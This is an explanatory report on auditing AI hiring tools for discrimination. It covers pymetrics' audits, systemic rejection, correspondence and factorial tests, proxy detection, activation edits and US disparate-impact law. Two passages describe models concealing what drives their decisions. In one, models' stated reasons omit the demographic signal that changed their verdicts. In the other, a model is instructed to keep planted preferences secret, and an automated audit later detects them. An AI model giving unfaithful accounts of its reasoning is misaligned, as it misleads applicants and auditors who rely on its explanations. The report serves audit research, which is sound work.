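### Why earlier audits found no problem

The results are surprising because pymetrics had done more than most vendors to prevent this. pymetrics (2023) says in a marketing paper that it proactively debiases every algorithm to comply with the US regulator's rules. Its researchers had published an analysis of real applicants that found no differences that would prompt scrutiny, but Bommasani and colleagues object that pymetrics reported only aggregate results. The example calculation in New York City's audit rules also appears to pool data.

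Pymetrics had also paid for an outside audit, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Computer scientists at Northeastern University inspected the company's code in the summer of 2020. To protect their independence, they had pymetrics pay through a grant to the university before it saw the findings, and they made the contract and budget public. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but they did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

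Before releasing a model, pymetrics applied it to a "bias group" of typically more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each protected group. The model had to reach a ratio of 0.8 with the cutoff at the 50th percentile and at the 70th. The auditors confirmed that the code ran this test correctly and that the models did not use demographic data as input. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by feeding in manipulated data about a client's employees. A careless data scientist could technically have released an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a colleague.

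This was a serious audit, and its findings are compatible with the later study's because the two examined different things. By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or look at groups defined by both race and sex. They did not assess whether the games predicted job performance. They also did not audit pymetrics' annual checks of how its models treated real applicants.

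A model can pass the test on past players and still fail it on applicants. Suppose a model favours quick decisions. Black and White players in the database may be equally quick on average, while the Black and White applicants for one finance job are not, perhaps because the employer recruits them from different places. Pymetrics also searched many combinations of features for one that passed, and some would pass partly by luck. Nobody has tested either explanation. Clients could also request changes to the standard process, and the audit did not cover those changes.

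Bana told Smith that she had expected these algorithms to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit at face value. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* similarly concluded from the early audits that vendors published that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings. Few vendors have done anything comparable. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

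### A vendor's comparison with language models

Pooling also limits the best-known comparison between language models and a hiring model already in use. All four authors of *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* work for Eightfold.ai, which makes the hiring model, Match Score. They had it and nine language models, all since superseded, rate about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They counted a score at or above each model's median as a selection. The table gives the lowest impact ratio for any group:

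| | Match Score | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | 0.933 | 0.997 | 0.850 |
| By race | 0.957 | 0.774 | 0.809 |
| By race and sex combined | 0.906 | 0.773 | 0.620 |

Match Score had the best ratio by race, and DeepSeek-R1 was the only language model with a ratio above 0.8. By sex, GPT-4o and one other model had better ratios than Match Score. Match Score was also the most accurate. Given one candidate who had succeeded in the hiring process and one who hadn't, it scored the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models.

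GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of White candidates and 65.9% of Black candidates. The parser had removed names from the résumés, so these gaps have a different source from those in the name experiments. Because the study combined jobs from many industries, the gaps could be partly because Asian candidates more often applied for jobs that closely matched their experience. Calculating separate ratios for each job would show whether this is the case.

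The accuracy result may also favour Match Score. Candidates counted as successful if, for example, they reached an on-site interview or received a job offer. If Eightfold's clients looked at Match Score when choosing whom to interview, it would partly be predicting its own effect on their decisions. The study is good evidence that an employer shouldn't assume a general-purpose model will pass the four-fifths rule. It is much weaker evidence that Match Score would pass in each job, and an auditor with no stake in the product would need to check that.

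### Rejection by every employer

An audit by group can't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection and suspected it would result from algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

To measure it, they compared the share of people rejected from every position with the share to expect if each position decided independently. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the expected share for someone who applies to $k$ positions is

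$$P(\text{rejected by all})=\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-s_j)$$

If every position had pymetrics' average rejection rate of 41.8% and decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The observed figures were 10% and 4%. The 10% is based on more than 35,000 people, but the 4% represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

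Part of the reason is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so pymetrics reused the same results for each application. Someone who played badly after a poor night's sleep would be scored on that result in every application for most of a year. Also, 42 models were each used for positions at more than one company, so anyone who applied to two positions that shared a model got the same score for both. Few applicants did this, so shared models explain little of the total.

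Real differences in how strong applicants are could produce most of the gap between 3% and 10%. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of passing any screen and the other half have a 36% chance. The average is 58%, as at pymetrics. Even if every employer assesses people separately, about 8.5% of those who apply to four positions will fail all four screens.

Bommasani and colleagues try to rule this out with the roughly 83,000 applications from the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which the share of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But those applicants were fictitious, and the experimenters had designed their résumés to be equally appealing. With no strong or weak candidates, employers had much less reason to agree about whom to reject, so the comparison can't show that ordinary employers would reject real applicants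 independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of information about applicants' quality affects this finding, but not the one about adverse impact.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. Pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939, each of whom passed at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each applicant to models that had screened someone with whom the applicant had at least one model in common. This gave the average applicant 145 models to choose from instead of 1.23. Applicants had to apply to 25 models drawn at random from their set for the chance of being rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

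Passing a screening model only means that a recruiter might read the application. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the outcome that matters is who gets a job, and that monoculture, in which many firms use the same algorithm, needn't leave more people without jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both use the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they use different rankings, they still hire two people and leave one out. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by the next, because the candidates ranked higher have already taken jobs.

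This is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms raise unemployment, but it is less reassuring about who goes without work. Someone left out this year may be hired next year if rankings differ, but can miss out each time if one ranking lasts. Long unemployment does people more harm than several short spells. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture has other drawbacks, since several different algorithms together can contain more information about candidates than one alone.

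They think it is unclear whether monoculture makes the exclusion of a whole racial group more likely. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would guarantee that group's exclusion, while a mixture might give some of its members a chance. If no algorithm was that extreme, sharing one would be safer. They also argue that bias may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses the same algorithm. The pymetrics study partly supports this argument, because one vendor held comparable records for 156 employers and could run the same applicants through hundreds of models. Researchers could benefit from this only because the vendor agreed to share its data.

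## Tracing a preference to its cause: changed inputs, proxy tests and model internals

An outcome audit can show that the software company's tool shortlists 35% of applicants from University A and 17.5% of the others, but not which feature causes the gap. The tool might respond to the university's name, to the home town and alumni club that appear alongside it, or to a résumé style that its careers office teaches. The company needs to know which, because deleting the university's name will do little if the tool relies on the alumni club. Anyone who can submit applications can investigate by changing them and running the tool again. Other methods require access to the model's code or the numbers it computes internally.

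### A correspondence test for universities

A correspondence test for this tool could work as follows:

1. Take several hundred real résumés for the job. Include plenty of borderline ones, since a small preference can't change the result for someone far above or below the cutoff.
2. Remove anything else that identifies the university, such as clubs, campus jobs and the home town.
3. Make one copy of each résumé that names University A and others that name comparison universities, with the same degree, grade and year. If there is only enough money to run one copy of each, assign the university at random.
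4. Run every copy several times with the employer's own prompt, model and cutoff.
5. Compare the copies of each résumé with each other, then average the differences.

The meaning of the result depends on which universities are compared. To isolate prestige, Howell and colleagues chose less prestigious universities in the same states as Harvard and Stanford, so region is unlikely to explain a difference.

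Suppose the company tests 400 résumés, each in one version from A and one from elsewhere:

| | Other version advanced | Other version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A version advanced** | 120 | 34 |
| **A version rejected** | 10 | 236 |

The name of the university changed the result for 44 résumés, 34 times in favour of A and 10 times against. The effect is (34 − 10) / 400, or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that disagree, gives

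$$z=\frac{34-10}{\sqrt{34+10}}\approx 3.6$$

This is far above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the same selection rates (38.5% and 32.5%) had come from two separate groups of 400 applicants, *z* would be only 1.8.

In this example the two groups of real applicants are equally qualified, so a 6-point effect would leave most of the 17.5-point gap unexplained. The rest of the gap would have to come from features that the test removed, such as the alumni club. The company could check this by restoring those features one at a time.

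Repeated runs matter because a language model can score the same résumé differently each time. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) ran each of its 210 résumés 20 times per model, even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to make answers least random. But more runs are a poor substitute for more résumés. With $n$ résumés and $m$ runs of each version, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

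where $\sigma_b$ is how much the true effect differs between résumés and $\sigma_w$ is how much a score varies between runs. If these are 0.5 and 0.3 points, going from one run to 20 reduces the variance by 40%. Testing 20 times as many résumés reduces it by 95%.

### Estimating the weight of every feature

A factorial design varies several features at once, in every combination. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used this design to create 10,800 profiles of software developers that varied in skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, past employers, education and first name. The researchers, who all work at the freelance marketplace Malt, had Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded, score each profile against 16 project descriptions, for a total of 172,800 pairs. They ran every pair three times, and the score changed in only 2.48% of pairs.

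They then fitted a regression:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\varepsilon$$

Each $x$ describes one feature, and its $\beta$ is the average number of points that the feature adds or subtracts. Because the features vary independently here, each $\beta$ measures a causal effect. With real applicants, the same kind of regression would mix the effect of a university with the effects of everything correlated with it. The sum of the feature effects accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The largest penalties were for too little experience and for having no history on the platform, while names and education had very little weight on average.

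An average can hide a preference. Suppose a model gives inexperienced men 5 points and experienced men 7, but gives inexperienced women 5.5 and experienced women 6.5. If half of each sex is experienced, men and women both average 6, and a test that only swaps names shows no average difference. But experienced men score half a point above experienced women, and experienced applicants are the ones likely to get interviews. A factorial design can detect this if the analysis includes terms for combinations of features. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the weights on some qualifications varied with the applicant's apparent sex and ethnicity.

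Twenty features with two values each combine into more than a million profiles, although a random sample is enough to estimate the average weights. Many of the profiles will be unlike any real applicant, because experience, pay and reputation tend to rise together. Hoffmann and colleagues accept these unrealistic profiles in order to separate the features' effects.

### An audit with real teaching applications

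For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications instead of invented profiles. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and transcribed the interviews. As far as they knew, the district didn't use an algorithm, so they built a simple one. It gave a language model the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript, and asked for a summary and several scores from 1 to 5, including an overall hiring recommendation.

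The study began with an outcome audit of GPT-3.5's scores. When only applicants who scored a 5 counted as selected, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants did better, and with a cutoff of 3 there was almost no difference. The estimates were imprecise.

For the correspondence test, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed the name and removed anything that could contradict it, including titles, pronouns, mentions of a husband or wife, references to ethnic background and the location of jobs held during college. They also replaced each applicant's college with one chosen at random from three large Texas universities with similar rankings and diverse student bodies, so that the college couldn't also signal race.

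They next checked that the models inferred the intended race and sex from the applicant's name, by asking each model to state both. The answers usually matched in more than 90% of cases. Most exceptions came from weaker models that refused to answer or wrote nonsense. Without this check, a finding of no effect might only mean that the model hadn't connected the name with a group.

The eight versions of one application share its strengths and weaknesses, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Gaebler and colleagues allowed for this by clustering the errors in their regression by original application. The eight models they tested, all since superseded, generally scored women and racial minorities moderately higher.

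To see whether the pattern depended on the prompt's wording, they had GPT-4 produce four new versions by translating the prompt into another language and back. They also tried leaving out the summary or the interview, adding official guidance against discrimination, and replacing the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time, though they ran these checks only on GPT-3.5. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests post-training as the cause, but the experiment couldn't test that.

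### How a correspondence test can mislead

A name is an imperfect signal of race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name can also suggest class and culture. Gaebler and colleagues chose the 20 names per group that most strongly predicted race and sex in a sample of North Carolina voters. These names are clear signals but unusual, so the result may not apply to a Black applicant called Michael Johnson. Using many names lets the auditor check whether a few of them produce the whole effect.

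A university can signal more than an applicant's race, which makes it harder to interpret as a proxy. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models infer race from a college by adding membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés. They compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities and have broadly comparable academic standing. They acknowledge that any difference could still reflect prestige or academic focus. Morehouse is also a men's college, so it signals sex too.

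Changing several things at once causes a similar problem. In Keita and colleagues' salary experiment, some of the affiliations and descriptive words that changed along with the name might matter for the job. One attempt to isolate names and pronouns used only eight résumés and produced a salary gap of $63. The confidence interval, from −$563 to $729, is too wide to show whether names and pronouns alone affect salary.

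Edited résumés can also become implausible. When Arcuschin and colleagues had a model edit loan applications, one applicant ended up with the name Miguel Garcia and a Hindu affiliation. The odd combination itself could affect a model's output.

The format of the question can affect the result as much as the feature being tested. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran published their plan before running name tests in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones. An auditor should therefore copy the employer's setup exactly and repeat the test when the employer changes it.

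The auditor also has to test everything the recruiter will read. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) had models summarise résumés and found that changing the candidate's name barely affected the factual parts of the summaries. The effects were concentrated in the evaluation of the candidate, so an audit of the extracted facts alone would have missed them.

### Testing whether the tool recognises better applicants

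A tool that picked applicants by lottery would pass every test described so far, so employers also need to know whether their tool responds to real differences in qualifications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates two requirements. Criterion validity means that relevant qualifications affect the decision, and discriminant validity means that irrelevant features don't.

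It is hard to know which of two applicants is better, so Castleman and colleagues created résumés whose relative quality they knew in advance. They took 186 real job descriptions, listed the required and preferred qualifications in each, and had language models write a résumé with exactly the required ones. They then removed one to three required qualifications to create a worse applicant, or added one to three preferred ones to create a better applicant. To create equally qualified pairs, they reworded résumés without changing the qualifications, then added different signals of race and sex.

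The models could choose either applicant or neither. These are some of the results for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Chose the better applicant | Chose neither of two equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |

Either column would be misleading on its own. Gemma was very good at finding the better applicant, but it usually picked one even when the two were equally good. Llama seems good at recognising equal applicants, but that is partly because it often declined to choose.

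These figures average the results for applicants who differed by one, two or three qualifications. When applicants differed by just one, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-5 did so 83% or 90% of the time. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices was 9 percentage points lower on average. All these models are out of date, but employers can generate new tests from their own job descriptions whenever they change models.

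The method only covers cases where one applicant has everything the other has and more. Most hard decisions involve trade-offs, such as more experience against a more relevant degree, and the tests provide no right answer for those. Even the simple cases can be debatable. *Can AI Judge You?* used a similar design and asked 15 experts whether its résumés suited the jobs as intended. Their average agreement was 81%. Neither study measured job performance, so a tool could pass the tests and still have a preference for University A that doesn't help predict who will do the job well.

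### Finding proxies inside a model

With access to the model, an auditor can look for the part of it that acts as a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a bank to show why checking outcomes isn't enough. The bank approves people from mostly White postcodes. To hide this, it also approves people from mostly Black postcodes who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline one. Approval rates are now equal across races, but the bank is still using postcodes as a proxy for race.

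Their definition has two parts. A component of the model is a proxy in use if it is associated with the trait and also influences the output. The component can be a single feature or any intermediate calculation. For a component $X$ and a trait $Z$, they measure association as

$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the measure used in the hiring game for how evenly jobs were spread. $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the component once the trait is known. The association is 1 if the component and the trait each determine the other exactly, and 0 if they are unrelated.

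One way to measure a component's influence is to replace its value for one person with its value for another person, chosen at random, and leave everything else unchanged. The influence is the probability that the decision changes.

The detection procedure calculates both numbers for every component and reports those for which both exceed a chosen threshold. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable. If it isn't, a repair procedure replaces part of the calculation with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

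In one demonstration, Datta and colleagues deleted the column for sex from census-style data on about 48,000 people, then trained a decision tree to predict high incomes. The procedure flagged the tree's first question, which was about relationship status and had "husband" and "wife" among its possible answers. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proves that the procedure finds every case that fits the paper's definition, and reports that it found more proxies than removing features associated with the trait did.

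Choosing the threshold is difficult because an auditor who ignored associations below 0.05 could miss a serious disparity. Suppose the software company deletes the university, and its retrained tool recommends everyone flagged by home town and alumni club. As before, the flag covers 90% of A graduates and 5% of the others. Its association with attending A is 0.42, and its influence is 0.34. But its association with sex is only about 0.02, even though the resulting impact ratio for women is 0.43. The association with sex is so low because most men and most women have no flag, so the flag is little help in predicting most people's sex.

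The procedure also needs data on the trait and a model owner who isn't trying to hide anything. The published version works on linear models, decision trees and similar designs, but not on language models. It can miss a proxy made up of many weak components, such as a combination of ordinary words.

### Predicting the trait from what remains

A simpler test is to train a separate model to predict the trait from the information the tool receives. The auditor trains this model on some applicants and tests it on others. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the flag for home town and alumni club gives 0.925 for University A.

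Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teaching applications they studied, but a simple model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the text. Previous jobs or dialect might provide the clues. Hiding names and pronouns from the screening model also made little difference to its impact ratios.

A high AUC shows that a tool could infer the trait, but not that it does. Almost any detailed résumé contains enough information to guess someone's sex, and a model can use the same information to assess their experience. A low AUC is more reassuring, but a better predictor might still be able to infer the trait from the same data.

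### What feature attribution can establish

Vendors often explain a score by dividing it among the applicant's features. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from the average score and adds the features one at a time. It credits each feature with the change it causes, averaged over every order in which they could be added. With two features, $u$ for the university and $c$ for the club, the university's share is

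$$\phi_u=\tfrac12\big[v(u)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(u,c)-v(c)\big]$$

where $v$ is the expected score when only the listed features are known.

Suppose all A graduates belong to the alumni club and nobody else does. The tool uses only club membership, giving members a score of 35% and everyone else 17.5%, so the average is 21%. For an A graduate, SHAP divides the 14-point difference from the average between university and club membership. One version of SHAP estimates unknown features from known ones. Since university and club membership each reveal the other, each gets 7 points. Another version fills in unknown features at random from other applicants, so university gets nothing and club membership gets all 14 points.

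Both versions are in common use, and although they score the university differently, both scores are correct. The university gets 7 points in one because A graduates benefit, and none in the other because deleting it would change nothing. Neither score shows that the club is standing in for the university, or whether A graduates do the job better. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a causal reading of such methods often requires extra assumptions. SHAP is useful for deciding what to test, and a correspondence test can then measure what actually changes.

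### Searching for preferences that nobody suspects

All these methods start with a feature someone already suspects. A subgroup scan instead searches the company's records for combinations of features with unusual selection rates. Datta and colleagues describe one such system, by Tramèr and others, which looks for associations within subpopulations. A scan could find that a tool selects women and men at similar rates overall but rejects women who have changed careers.

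False discoveries are a serious problem because there are so many possible groups. Twenty yes-or-no features define 9,920 groups if the scan combines up to three of them. About 500 of those groups would look significant at the 5% level even if the tool had no preferences. A good way to guard against this is to search one half of the data and test the flagged groups on the other half. With 500 flagged groups, a significance threshold of 0.05/500, or 0.0001, keeps the chance of even one false confirmation below 5%.

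Clustering can help when nobody has recorded the relevant feature. The auditor converts the résumés to vectors, groups similar ones without using the tool's decisions, and compares selection rates between the groups. Someone then reads the résumés in a group with a surprisingly low rate and tries to identify what they share, which might be a two-column layout. But the groups mostly reflect whatever varies most in the text, usually occupation, so résumés containing a phrase the tool prefers could easily be spread across all of them.

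Arcuschin and colleagues automated the whole process for language models. Their program sorts the applications into ten clusters, and a separate model reads three from each and proposes features that might affect decisions. For each feature, it writes one version of an application that adds or strengthens the feature and another that removes it. Another model discards features whose edits also change something else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates. The program then runs the paired versions through the model under audit, starting with 20 applications per cluster and doubling that number at each stage. It stops early if the evidence becomes very strong or a significant result becomes very unlikely, which cuts the cost by about a third.

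To limit false discoveries, the program divides the 5% significance level by the number of features tested. With 100 features, each needs a *p*-value below 0.0005. The 6-point effect in the example with 400 résumés would just pass. If 30 pairs had favoured A and 14 had favoured the others, the program would miss the resulting 4-point effect. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) searched model-written stories for traits linked to demographic groups. They instead tested each trait at the 5% level and found several hundred associations per group. At that threshold, some are probably due to chance, so the list is better used as a source of ideas than as a set of findings.

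In the hiring test, which used 1,336 résumés and seven models, the automated search found effects of sex and race that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found that QwQ-32B accepted applicants 4 percentage points more often when their résumés showed Spanish ability, although the job description didn't mention languages. The earlier researchers hadn't tested for this effect. In lending, two models favoured applications written in a formal tone.

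Arcuschin and colleagues also planted preferences in a model by giving it hidden instructions. The program found 34 of the 40 preferences that the model had been told to keep secret, and correctly identified the direction of each one it found. A preference planted by an explicit instruction may be easier to find than one that arises in training.

The search could miss a preference for University A in two ways. It tests only features that the proposing model suggests, although an auditor can add others by hand. It also discards any feature that the audited model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant responses, because the aim was to find unmentioned influences. If the model praised applicants for attending A that often, the program would drop the university from its results. An employer who wants to find every preference would need to turn that filter off.

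### Realistic prompts and internal edits

Karvonen and Marks tested whether models that pass a simple name test also pass a realistic one. They used 111 résumés from the information technology sector, and every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In the simple test, the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants was below 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models tested.

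The researchers then added the name, location and culture of a real company, taken from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no. Asking them for reasoning first removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gaps reached 12 points and favoured Black and female applicants. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. These models are now out of date, but an employer that tests a new model with a bare prompt could miss similar gaps.

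The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the preference. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of race or sex. With its longer reasoning turned on, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal was changed, but none of its explanations for those résumés mentioned the signal.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the preference inside the open-weight models. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each word or part of a word as a vector of numbers called activations. They took a separate set of artificial texts, recorded the average activations for Black-associated and White-associated versions, and subtracted one average from the other. Rescaling the difference gave a direction $u$ along which the two groups differed. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

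While the model reads a résumé, the edit changes each activation vector $v$ to

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

Here $v\cdot u$ measures how far the vector extends along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, the edit sets everyone's value to 2 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

The edit typically reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the gaps in the college test, which had been as large as 7.6 points in one of the harder settings. Since the direction came from texts unrelated to colleges, this suggests the models were inferring race from Howard and Morehouse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a direction that separates Black from White names might also carry associations with class or prestige.

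The edit had little effect on most models' general performance. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Gemma 2, but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Where there had been no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Employers can't make this edit to a commercial model they only access online. They also have to know which trait to remove. Someone could try to build a direction for University A in the same way, but Karvonen and Marks tested only race and sex.

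### Internal differences without a gap in hiring

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied three small open-weight models and found that a model's internal activations can differ between groups even when it treats the groups the same. They found a direction for expertise by comparing activations for statements by people who had studied a topic for years with those for statements by beginners. They then gave each applicant an expertise score, which measures how far the model's activations lie along that direction.

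They tested whether the direction affects decisions by pushing the activations along it while the model evaluated 111 résumés:

| Hiring rate | Pushed towards novice | No change | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The internal scores differed between demographic groups, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can underestimate bias, since another prompt or further training might bring it out. The results of Karvonen and Marks make this plausible, because they found gaps only after adding realistic details. Running the three small models with the same details would be a good test.

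The internal differences by themselves are weak evidence of a problem. A large artificial change along the direction can alter a decision even if the small natural differences between groups never do. The direction also may not measure what its name suggests, since rejected applicants in Llama 3 8B often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. An auditor who found such a difference should treat it as a reason to run more correspondence tests, not as a finding of discrimination.

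### Comparing the methods

The software company could find the gap for University A with little effort by scanning its own records, then use a correspondence test to measure how much of the gap comes from the university's name. It would need to examine the model itself only to trace the rest.

| Method | Needs | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence test | Ability to submit applications | The effect of one chosen feature | Proxies left unchanged, and features nobody thought to test |
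| Factorial design | Thousands of runs | The weight of many features and combinations | How the tool treats realistic applicants |
| Validity test | Résumés with a known order of merit | Failure to recognise better applicants | Trade-offs and job performance |
| Proxy-use detection | The model's code and data on the trait | The component acting as a proxy | Proxies spread over many weak components |
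| Predicting the trait | The tool's inputs and data on the trait | Whether the tool could infer the trait | Whether it does |
| Feature attribution | Many runs or the model's code | Features worth testing | Causes, when features go together |
| Subgroup scan | Records of applicants and decisions | Unexpected gaps between groups | Causes, and features nobody recorded |
| Automated search | Ability to submit many applications | Effects of features that another model proposes | Small effects and features it doesn't propose |
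| Internal directions | The model's weights and a known trait | Differences that may not show in decisions | Whether they matter in practice |

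## What the law requires and how it has worked

No US federal statute forbids employers from favouring graduates of one university, so the law normally covers such a preference only through its effect on a protected group. The software company's tool passes the four-fifths rule for women when it shortlists graduates of University A at twice the rate of everyone else. If the company takes the 200 applicants with the highest scores, the tool fails the rule badly, and a rejected woman may have a strong case. A man from another university who lost his place for the same reason has no such case, because men as a group did well.

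### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Unintended preferences mostly fall under disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high-school education or a pass on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

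A claim has three steps, as set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memo from the Justice Department office that advises federal agencies on the law:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
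3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step doesn't always require the applicant to find the feature responsible. Title VII lets a court treat the whole selection process as one practice if she can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. But she needs selection rates for each group, which only the employer or the vendor has. She usually gets them through a court order, after her case survives an early attempt to dismiss it.

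At the second step, the company could point out that 86% of the people on its shortlist are qualified. That is evidence that the tool finds good applicants, but it doesn't support giving extra weight to University A.

The third step suits software well, because anyone with the model and the data can run an alternative on the same applicants. When the company's model is given qualifications as well as the university, its top 200 are all qualified, and the impact ratio for women is 0.69. A tool that ignored the university and chose 200 of the 500 qualified applicants at random would also select 200 qualified people, so the company would lose nothing by switching, and the expected ratio would be 1.00.

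In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that such alternatives are common, because many different models can predict an outcome about equally well, and that companies should have a duty to search for them. Real cases will be less tidy than the example, since two models rarely perform identically, and an alternative that looks fairer on past data may not be fairer for new applicants. Current law also places the burden of finding an alternative on the applicant, who is least able to run the search.

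### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to close, by 30 September 2025, almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact (Paretti, *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, 2025). The EEOC's web page on AI and fairness in hiring was gone when the National Law Review checked in March 2026.

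The Office of Legal Counsel's memo followed on 9 June 2026. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, which pressures employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam after White firefighters did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim, but the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

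To avoid this conflict, the Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and makes each of the three steps harder for applicants. Applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the gap. The Office presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. Any alternative must work just as well, and a reasonable dispute about its cost or effectiveness is enough to defeat it.

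On this reading, a preference for University A would almost certainly be lawful however much it lowered women's selection rate, because a link between a degree and programming skill is plausible. The name Jared has no such link, but an applicant would first have to isolate it from thousands of other features, and the employer would probably defend the tool as a whole as a kind of aptitude test.

A doctrine concerned only with hidden intent also applies poorly to a preference that nobody intended. An employer that learned of the preference and kept it would be an exception. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally good alternative can support an inference of discrimination, so an audit that found both the preference and an equally good way to remove it could still matter a great deal.

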